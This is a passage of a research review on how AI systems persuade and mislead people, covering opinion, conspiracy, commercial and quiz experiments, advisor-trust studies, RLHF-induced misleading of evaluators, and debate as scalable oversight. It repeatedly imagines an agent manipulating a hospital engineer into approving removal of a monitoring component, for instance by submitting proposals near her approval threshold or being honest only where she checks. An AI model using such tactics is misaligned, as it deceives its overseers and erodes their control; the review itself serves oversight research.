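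The false claims themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model told to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts to include false ones.

They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points. Under those conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30 percent of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. If each claim took ten minutes to check, a listener would need nearly four hours to check them all.

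People did not notice the errors on their own. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. An overseer's feeling of being well informed after reading an agent's case is therefore weak evidence that the case is true.

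### Who changed their minds, and for how long

AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI led by 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and by 5.4 points among those at the 75th. These figures compare AI with humans, so they do not show directly how far the AI moved each group. The participants were also members of the public, and someone who knows more about rail policy than three quarters of online volunteers may still know much less about it than an engineer knows about her own software.

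The AI's lead was also smaller among people who already leaned towards its side (3.7 points) than among those who leaned the other way (8.7 points). People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which probably explains part of the difference.

Of those who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human groups. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 counts towards the 48 percent, and a few people would have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat, so 48 percent is not the share of firm convictions that the AI overturned. But a shift as small as 45 to 55 may be enough to change the decision of an overseer who has to approve or refuse.

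Most of the change faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their attitudes a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 project, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

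A single conversation therefore produced few lasting conversions, but some effects hold up better over short periods. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue increased people's intellectual humility, and the increase was just as large two weeks later. Two weeks is too short to compare with ten months, but it is long enough for someone to approve a change while the effect lasts.

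### Answers that are right or wrong

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on quiz questions, which, unlike political questions, have known correct answers. They used ten questions with two possible answers each and paid people for accuracy. An AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

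People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when the AI argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders who earned money for misleading people lowered accuracy only to 62.4 percent. The AI's false arguments spoiled about 15 of every 70 answers people would otherwise have got right, while its true arguments corrected about 12 of every 30 they would have got wrong. At those rates, listening to the AI would improve accuracy on average if it argued for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time.

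These judgments were not robust, although participants still rejected most of the wrong answers and followed the AI's false arguments less as the quiz went on. The questions had answers that could be looked up, but the researchers had banned web searches, so participants were in much the same position as an engineer who has no time to run her test.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against that theory. An automated fact check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

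A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects. On average, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but large changes were more common. Sixteen percent of people moved at least 40 points towards disbelief when the AI argued against the theory, while 7 percent moved that far towards belief when it argued in favor.

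Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote the theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and hardly affected its power to debunk them. Sometimes the model started gathering accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But a persuader can also mislead with true statements. In the experiments without this instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points. The hospital engineer's agent could mislead her by giving her several true facts about slow screens and leaving out the one kind of fault that only the component catches.

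Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently train a model to resist instructions to mislead, but an overseer who is there in case that training fails cannot rely on it.

After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, people had a second conversation in which they were told that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief in the theory then fell below its level before GPT-4o promoted it. An engineer would get such a correction only if someone had already discovered that the claims were false. Corrections also may not teach people to spot the next falsehood. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people became less accurate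 over four weeks at judging new items without the AI's help.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to post it. None of the four models clearly increased the proportion of people willing to post in favor of a theory, even though three of them had greatly increased private belief. The posts were hypothetical, but an employer might still try asking overseers to publish their reasons for an approval under their own names, in case that prompts the same caution.

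### Buying a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog. They randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
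|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an average accuracy score, in which anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The fairest comparison is between the two chatbots without labels or concealment, because they differed only in whether they tried to persuade. Persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. The labels made no statistically clear difference to what people chose. The chatbot that hid its aim was less persuasive, but it still led to more sponsored choices than the neutral one.

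Shoppers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, which suggests they did not feel they had made a bad choice. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points.

Many of the books would presumably have suited a reader equally well. In that respect, the choice resembles the analysts' decisions in the coin-flip trial. People may be especially easy to steer when no option is plainly wrong, because they see no reason to reject the suggestion.

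### Policy, finance, health and morals

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI model Gemini 3 Pro in three subject areas with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. The comparison group read cards that also favored one side, so the results measure the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

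| Subject | Changed sides after reading the cards | Changed sides after talking to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% |
| Health | 46% | 41% |

These percentages count only people who initially leaned against the side the cards or the AI favored. The AI in this comparison had a hidden goal but also instructions not to deceive anyone. Its deficit on health could be due to chance.

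The differences between topics may have come from the materials or the model as much as from the participants, so they don't show that people judge health claims more soundly. The health cards resembled reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training restricted what it would say.

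In another version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, the share of its replies containing such tactics rose from about 9 percent to 30 percent, but the model was no more successful at changing minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to persuade people. The extra tactics did help in the health conversations, where 55 percent of people changed sides. An overseer who looks only for threats and flattery could therefore miss much of an AI system's influence.

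Moral judgments have received less study. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults rate on a nine-point scale how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a participant had rated harshly and for strictness about acts they had rated mildly. On average, harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

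The chatbot nearly always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the experiment was small and needs repeating. The participants were also judging strangers, so their changed ratings do not show that an overseer would abandon a limit she had set for herself.

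### Agreement and action

An overseer's approval is an action, and a persuader's effect on what people do can differ from its effect on what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI systems ask 14,779 UK adults to support various causes, including by signing real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

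The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The strategy that gained the most signatures let the AI combine all the others, including emotional appeals and requests for small commitments, and raised signing by 24 points. The researchers compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they might have missed a moderate link between attitudes and actions.

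Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. If the engineer is already half inclined to remove the component, her agent may be able to get her approval by making the next step feel easy, without any new argument about whether the component is redundant. Her employer might then see her approvals increase without any change in her recorded opinions.

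### From paid volunteers to overseers

Most of these effects are arguably modest. Many of the shifts lie between 8 and 14 points on a 100-point scale, and they are averages, so some people hardly moved. The policy questions had no consequences for the participants, who were paid to take part and had no particular reason to resist. A £1 donation or a free book is also a small sacrifice. Outside an experiment, most people would not spend 14 minutes reading an AI system's case for a rail policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as a barrier to large-scale persuasion.

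An overseer has better reasons and better means to resist persuasion. But the difficulty of getting someone's attention does not protect her, because reading the agent's case is part of her job.

A modest average shift in ratings can also have a large effect on decisions that depend on a threshold. Suppose a reviewer approves any proposal she rates above 50, and the agent's arguments add 13 points to every rating. She would still refuse a proposal she had rated 20, but she would now approve those she had rated between 38 and 50. If the agent chooses which proposals to submit, it can submit mostly ones she would otherwise rate just below 50.

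Limiting the length and speed of the agent's messages would help somewhat, but the slowed AI still shifted opinion by nearly 10 points, about as much as a coached debater. An employer could go further and allow the agent only as many claims as the reviewer has time to check, which would also address the accuracy problem. Waiting before making a decision would only partly help, since more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

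The engineer's agent would also return the next day, after learning which arguments had failed, and she would have had a chance to learn from its mistakes.

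## Repeated advice from an AI that is often wrong

In most of the single-conversation experiments, people had never dealt with their persuader before, so they had no record to judge it by. But if an agent keeps misleading an engineer who reviews its work every day, she ought to notice and give its next argument less weight. Psychologists disagree about how readily people do this.

### Vigilance or trust by default

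*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, so without these mechanisms listening would often do people more harm than good, and human communication could hardly have lasted. The paper compares this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still watch where everyone is going.

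A vigilant listener checks a claim against what she already knows and considers whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Even three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before. But adults are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training, so they have to rely on what the speaker says and on the speaker's record.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, calls this "open vigilance" because its main purpose is to let people accept useful information. Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) concludes that it makes people "largely immune to mass persuasion". They reject claims that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers a good argument, and advertisers and propagandists can rarely do either. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000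 Hours, Mercier said he did not expect AI to make public debate much worse, but added that he knew little about language models. If someone used AI to make a worthless story compelling, he expected people to get feedback, catch on and stop listening.

Mercier's confidence applies mostly to mass persuasion, where few people pay attention and nobody can answer their objections. He accepts that a long personal exchange can change minds. An overseer has that kind of exchange with an agent every day, so she depends more on being able to learn from the agent's record.

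The rival view is that people trust by default. In Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and they usually don't consider that they might be deceived. *Belief* describes a stronger version, called Spinozan after Spinoza, in which people automatically believe whatever they take in and need effort to reject it.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues supported the default view with an experiment on supposed Hopi words. Participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Automatic acceptance disappeared in a later experiment that used statements whose falsehood would matter,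 such as "Patrick is a good father". Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default could notice a reason for suspicion if they were not already watching for one.

Both theories predict that the engineer would trust her agent less once she knew it had misled her, but they differ on how likely she is to find out for herself.

### Judging an advisor without an answer key

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the usual way psychologists study how people use advice. A "judge" makes an estimate, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, then sees an advisor's estimate and revises her own. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that judges give advice less weight than their own opinion, that they form a view of an advisor quickly, and that an advisor can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

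A judge can sometimes recognize a bad advisor without ever seeing the right answers, by noticing how often they agree. Suppose she is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions, the advisor is right on a share *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

of the questions. If she is right 70 percent of the time, she will agree with an advisor who is right 90 percent of the time on 66 percent of questions, and with one who is right half the time on only 50 percent. But if she is right only half the time herself, she will agree with every advisor on half the questions, and agreement will tell her nothing. It will mislead her if the advisor shares her errors or tailors its advice to her opinions.

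*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, or dated historical events. Participants got to know two computerized advisors and then chose which one to consult. Even without feedback, people could tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, but they also favored advisors who tended to agree with them. Given a choice between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while people without feedback were divided. The advisors only gave answers and could not argue for them.

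### One student's five conversations

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advisors that could argue. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were tricky enough that people got only about half of them right. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

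In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the advisor might not always be correct. The advisor built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

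The table follows an imaginary student through the third experiment, using questions from the study.

| Question | Her first answer | Always-wrong advisor argues for | Always-right advisor argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which way does a helium balloon move when a car accelerates? | Backwards (wrong) | Backwards | Forwards |
| 2. A sourdough starter doubles daily and fills its jar on day 10. When is the jar half full? | Day 9 (right) | Day 5 | Day 9 |
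| 3. Are there more legal chess positions or atoms in the universe? | Chess positions (wrong) | Chess positions | Atoms |
| 4. Is a person likelier to win the lottery or die on a one-mile drive to buy the ticket? | Die (right) | Win | Die |
| 5. Which hemisphere has more people? | Northern (right) | Southern | Southern |

Suppose she has the always-wrong advisor and gets feedback. She says the balloon will move backwards, the advisor agrees, and the screen shows that they are both wrong. In the second conversation, the advisor argues for day 5. She points out that the jar would then be full on day 6, and the screen confirms her answer. The advisor supports her mistake about chess, then talks her out of the right answer about the lottery. By the fifth conversation, she has seen it argue for four wrong answers in a row. She is about 95 percent sure that most people live in the northern hemisphere,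 but the advisor tells her they live in the southern. Of the students in her position, 21 percent gave up their correct answer, compared with 48 percent of those who received no feedback.

Without feedback, she would have had little evidence for telling the advisors apart, because each one agreed with her twice and disagreed with her twice in the first four conversations. The researchers chose the questions so that this would be true for everyone. An engineer who is usually right about her own software would have a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

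### What feedback changed

The four experiments differed in how sure people were about the final question, whether they learned the right answers, and who or what advised them. The table shows how often participants ended the fifth conversation with the advisor's answer.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
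| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about, so many would have changed their answers without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence. Someone who was 20 percent confident would therefore switch 40 percent of the time. The 61 percent rate of following an advisor that had just been wrong four times is well above that, but the advisor's influence accounts for only part of it.

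The third experiment, with 420 students, is a better test of whether judgments are robust. The researchers randomly decided who got feedback. On the final question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was harmful. Among students who got no feedback, 48 percent switched when the advisor had been wrong on every earlier question, and 38 percent switched when it had been right on every one. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the bad advisor was more persuasive, but the advisor's poor record didn't detectably reduce its influence either.

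Feedback also seems to have made students more likely to follow bad advice from an advisor with a good record. When the advisor had been right four times, 67 percent of students with feedback gave up a correct answer to follow its wrong advice, compared with 38 percent of those without feedback. These groups had only about 50 students each, and the first two experiments showed a much smaller difference, perhaps because nearly everyone followed the advisor anyway. Still, an agent could earn the same trust by being honest whenever the engineer could check.

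### Hints and human advisors

Some students in the third experiment saw only a hint stating that one answer was correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Conversations persuaded 42 percent of students overall, while hints persuaded 17 percent. When students received feedback, a good record made the AI's hints more persuasive too, so they may simply have learned how often its answers were right, without developing personal trust in it.

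The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. Its 263 decision-makers were adults recruited online, and all received feedback. The AI advisor was GPT-5, and the human advisors were other participants. Both had to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent of the time, including conversations in which they had agreed with the advisor from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before the advisor had a track record, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 50 percent of the time.

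A good track record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans often could not explain why their assigned answer was right. Humans arguing for a true answer still made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. An engineer may similarly give too little credit to a colleague who is repeatedly right about the agent but explains his reasoning badly.

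### Who resisted, and when the truth helped

Students who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues measured the trait with a questionnaire, and students who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Students who reported more study of physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first but were no better at resisting the advisor.

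Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion. When the AI's first message complimented the person, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people partly because they already sounded receptive. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

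True arguments had an advantage only when people began with high confidence. At 50 percent confidence, the AI was about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. At 90 percent, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mostly because people who were confidently right were harder to move. But confidence was a poor guide to when to resist. Of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence, 45 percent were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fool people, and an engineer may judge her own knowledge better, but her confidence still wouldn't prove that she was right.

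The advantage also appeared only in conversation, perhaps because people could test a claim by arguing with the AI. On the sourdough question, GPT-4.5 gave up the false answer in 54 percent of the conversations where it had to defend it. GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave in most often, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given in on the remaining questions too. People may not be able to rely on newer persuaders to abandon false claims when challenged.

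### What is left of the vigilance theory

Jones and colleagues found that a few minutes of feedback made students much more sceptical of a bad advisor, which supports the claim that people can learn whom to trust. Even without feedback, students resisted false arguments more often than true ones in the first four conversations. In the second experiment, the always-wrong advisor persuaded students in 53 percent of their early disagreements, compared with 83 percent for the always-right advisor. Yet by the fifth conversation, the two advisors were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

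The high trust at the start fits the default view better. Mercier writes, in a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, that changing people's minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust", along with demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. The AI advisor had no track record in the first conversation, yet people usually followed its advice. Mercier could answer that people already knew AI systems were well informed, so their trust had built up before the experiment.

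He could also object, as with the Hopi experiment, that participants had little at stake. Jones and colleagues did not pay them for accuracy, and few people care which way a balloon moves in a car. But the students who got feedback had no more at stake, and they did adjust. Liu and colleagues did pay for correct answers in their quiz, and the AI's false arguments still misled people. Higher stakes might make people look harder for signs of a bad advisor, but nobody has shown that this could replace feedback.

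*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people have nothing real to assess when they try to judge whether a language model is a trustworthy source. They can weigh a human expert's reputation and interests, but they invent a character for the model and judge that instead. This seems too pessimistic about track records, since participants who received feedback used the AI's track record more than they used a human's.

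The study is more convincing about motives. In the first experiment, students who had seen the always-wrong advisor fail repeatedly thought that someone was about as likely to have told it to mislead them as it was to have made mistakes. An engineer who could not tell these apart might report sabotage as a bug and keep using the agent. Knowing that an advisor was unreliable did not always stop people from following it. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent had adopted its final answer.

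### Studies that last for weeks

Jones and colleagues held all five conversations in one session, and those in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. They ran the tests without feedback only on students from one American university, and did not check whether anyone's new answers lasted. An advisor that is wrong every time is also unrealistic, because most employers would soon stop using it. A real agent would make far fewer errors, so an overseer would see less evidence of unreliability each day but would have many more days to collect it.

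Most research over longer periods has not tested whether people would catch an advisor that was trying to mislead them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes two examples. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognized its imperfections. In research on chess, players improved or stagnated depending on how they used an AI's feedback.

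*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's use of AI in three waves and suggests that their trust in it for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to check its work. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week experiment on personal advice. They talked to an AI that flattered and agreed with them, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. People with the agreeable AI still preferred advice from friends and family over advice from AI, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group on a seven-point scale. This shift away from people who could have offered an independent opinion was small, but it appeared early and persisted.

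### When an overseer learns whether she was right

For much of their work, overseers don't find out promptly whether they were right. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback may come late, be mixed up with the effects of other causes, or never come. Feedback on the hospital engineer's decisions varies in the same way.

| When she finds out | What she had to judge |
|---|---|
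| Within minutes or hours | Whether the component slows the software by a third; whether a log entry that the agent quotes exists; whether new code passes a test she wrote |
| After months, if ever | Whether the other monitor catches every fault; whether a change left a security hole; whether a new design is easy to maintain |
| Never | Whether extra speed is worth a thinner record; whether a proposal she refused would have worked |

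Slow feedback is hard to learn from because the agent may have won hundreds of other approvals by the time the feedback arrives. It can also be ambiguous. If hospitals complain less after a change, the change may have helped, or the hospitals may have bought faster computers. Feedback that comes through the agent's own report is not ground truth.

The engineer will therefore base most of her trust on the quick checks in the top row, and may then extend that trust to the other two rows. A hundred accurate timing claims are weak evidence that the agent is right about the other monitor, especially if the agent can predict what she will check. She could keep a separate record for each kind of decision to at least see where she has hardly any evidence.

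Her employer could also create quick feedback where there is none. Specialists could spend months finding the flaws in a few old proposals. The agent would then argue for those proposals among its new ones, and reviewers would learn the same day whether they were right to approve them. But if the agent recognized the old proposals and argued for them more honestly, the exercise would teach reviewers to trust it too much.

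## Human judges checking the work of stronger AI systems

An employer that wanted to test reviewers on old proposals would first need someone who could tell which proposals had flaws. Identifying flaws becomes harder as AI systems come to know more than the people who check them. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges evaluate the work of stronger AI systems. Researchers mostly test these methods on people with questions whose answers the researchers know but the participants probably don't.

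### Checking an answer with online research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 British freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the translation of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was, then read the answer and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers told them was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

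GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants who received its suggestions were right on 73 percent, and those who didn't were right on 74 percent. Participants each did about 16 hours of research, but both groups would have scored slightly higher by copying GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. When many participants found no evidence against an answer, they took that as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

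An empty search does provide some support. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75 percent of the time, and a search exposes one in five of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After an empty search, the chance that the answer is right rises from 75 percent to

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79 percent.

But confidence should fall to zero whenever a search exposes an error, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should have dropped, in this case to about 63 percent. It rose instead, so the participants probably gave too much weight to searches that found no error or read ambiguous findings as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

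Experts looked at the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. An overseer who asks an agent how to check its work may also get unhelpful suggestions, even if the agent is honest, because an agent that has overlooked something is unlikely to suggest looking for it.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed questions with an older model, GPT-3.5, which got 75 percent right on its own. Half of them had only this conversation and got 69 percent right. The other half also read a short argument for each answer and got 73 percent right, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

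These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better on hard questions than either did alone. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they exchanged no messages with the model. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Perhaps the participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

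The transcripts do not prove this, since people may also have talked longer about harder questions. But the strategy could produce such a gain without any skill at catching errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, so she would get about 65 right alone. The model gets 75 percent right, both on the questions she knows and on the rest. If she answers her 30 and copies the model on the other 70, she gets about 82 right, more than either would alone. If a better model gets 95 right, including all 30 that she knows, the same strategy also gets her 95, which is no improvement on the model.

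The explanation accounts for only part of the 2022 result. Bowman's participants also answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full, so they could rarely have known the answers themselves. On that task, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

### Systems trained to win approval

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some kinds of errors, the system may learn to make those errors.

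*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, which they could run. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a system before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

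The training made people approve the outputs more often but hardly made the outputs more correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one training method and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not simply stopped trying.

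The students usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers had rewarded the system during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test the student wrote. The programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests.

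In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with the original study's training. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that the system usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and the model that scored its answers was not given the passage. With this setup, a system can learn to sound convincing but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. After Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for one of the two methods used in the reading task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

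Wen's team replied that human evaluators often have limited information too. The critics did not repeat the tests with people. They examined the programming task less closely, but found that the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches systems to mislead. It is better evidence about the evaluators, who accepted many more errors from a system that had been rewarded for looking right. If a company trained its agent on the hospital engineer's approvals, she too could end up accepting more errors in claims she had no way to check.

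### Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results of early experiments with the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with a debate than with a single expert when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not.

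Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate helped human judges substantially, and their accuracy improved when the debaters were made more persuasive. But debaters in such experiments could cite verified quotations from the hidden text, which gave the judge some reliable evidence. When another team tested AI judges without hidden texts, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

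*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong about half the time.

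Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent after a debate and went from 61 to 60 percent after a conversation with the single adviser. Debate had a clear advantage among people who accepted the consensus. Among the sceptics, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules, and made sure about half of their participants began with a false belief about them. Ninety-two people each read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Among 80 people who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

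The published figures also make it possible to work out how many people changed their answers in each direction.

| Experiment | What the judges heard | Right answers they gave up | Wrong answers they corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
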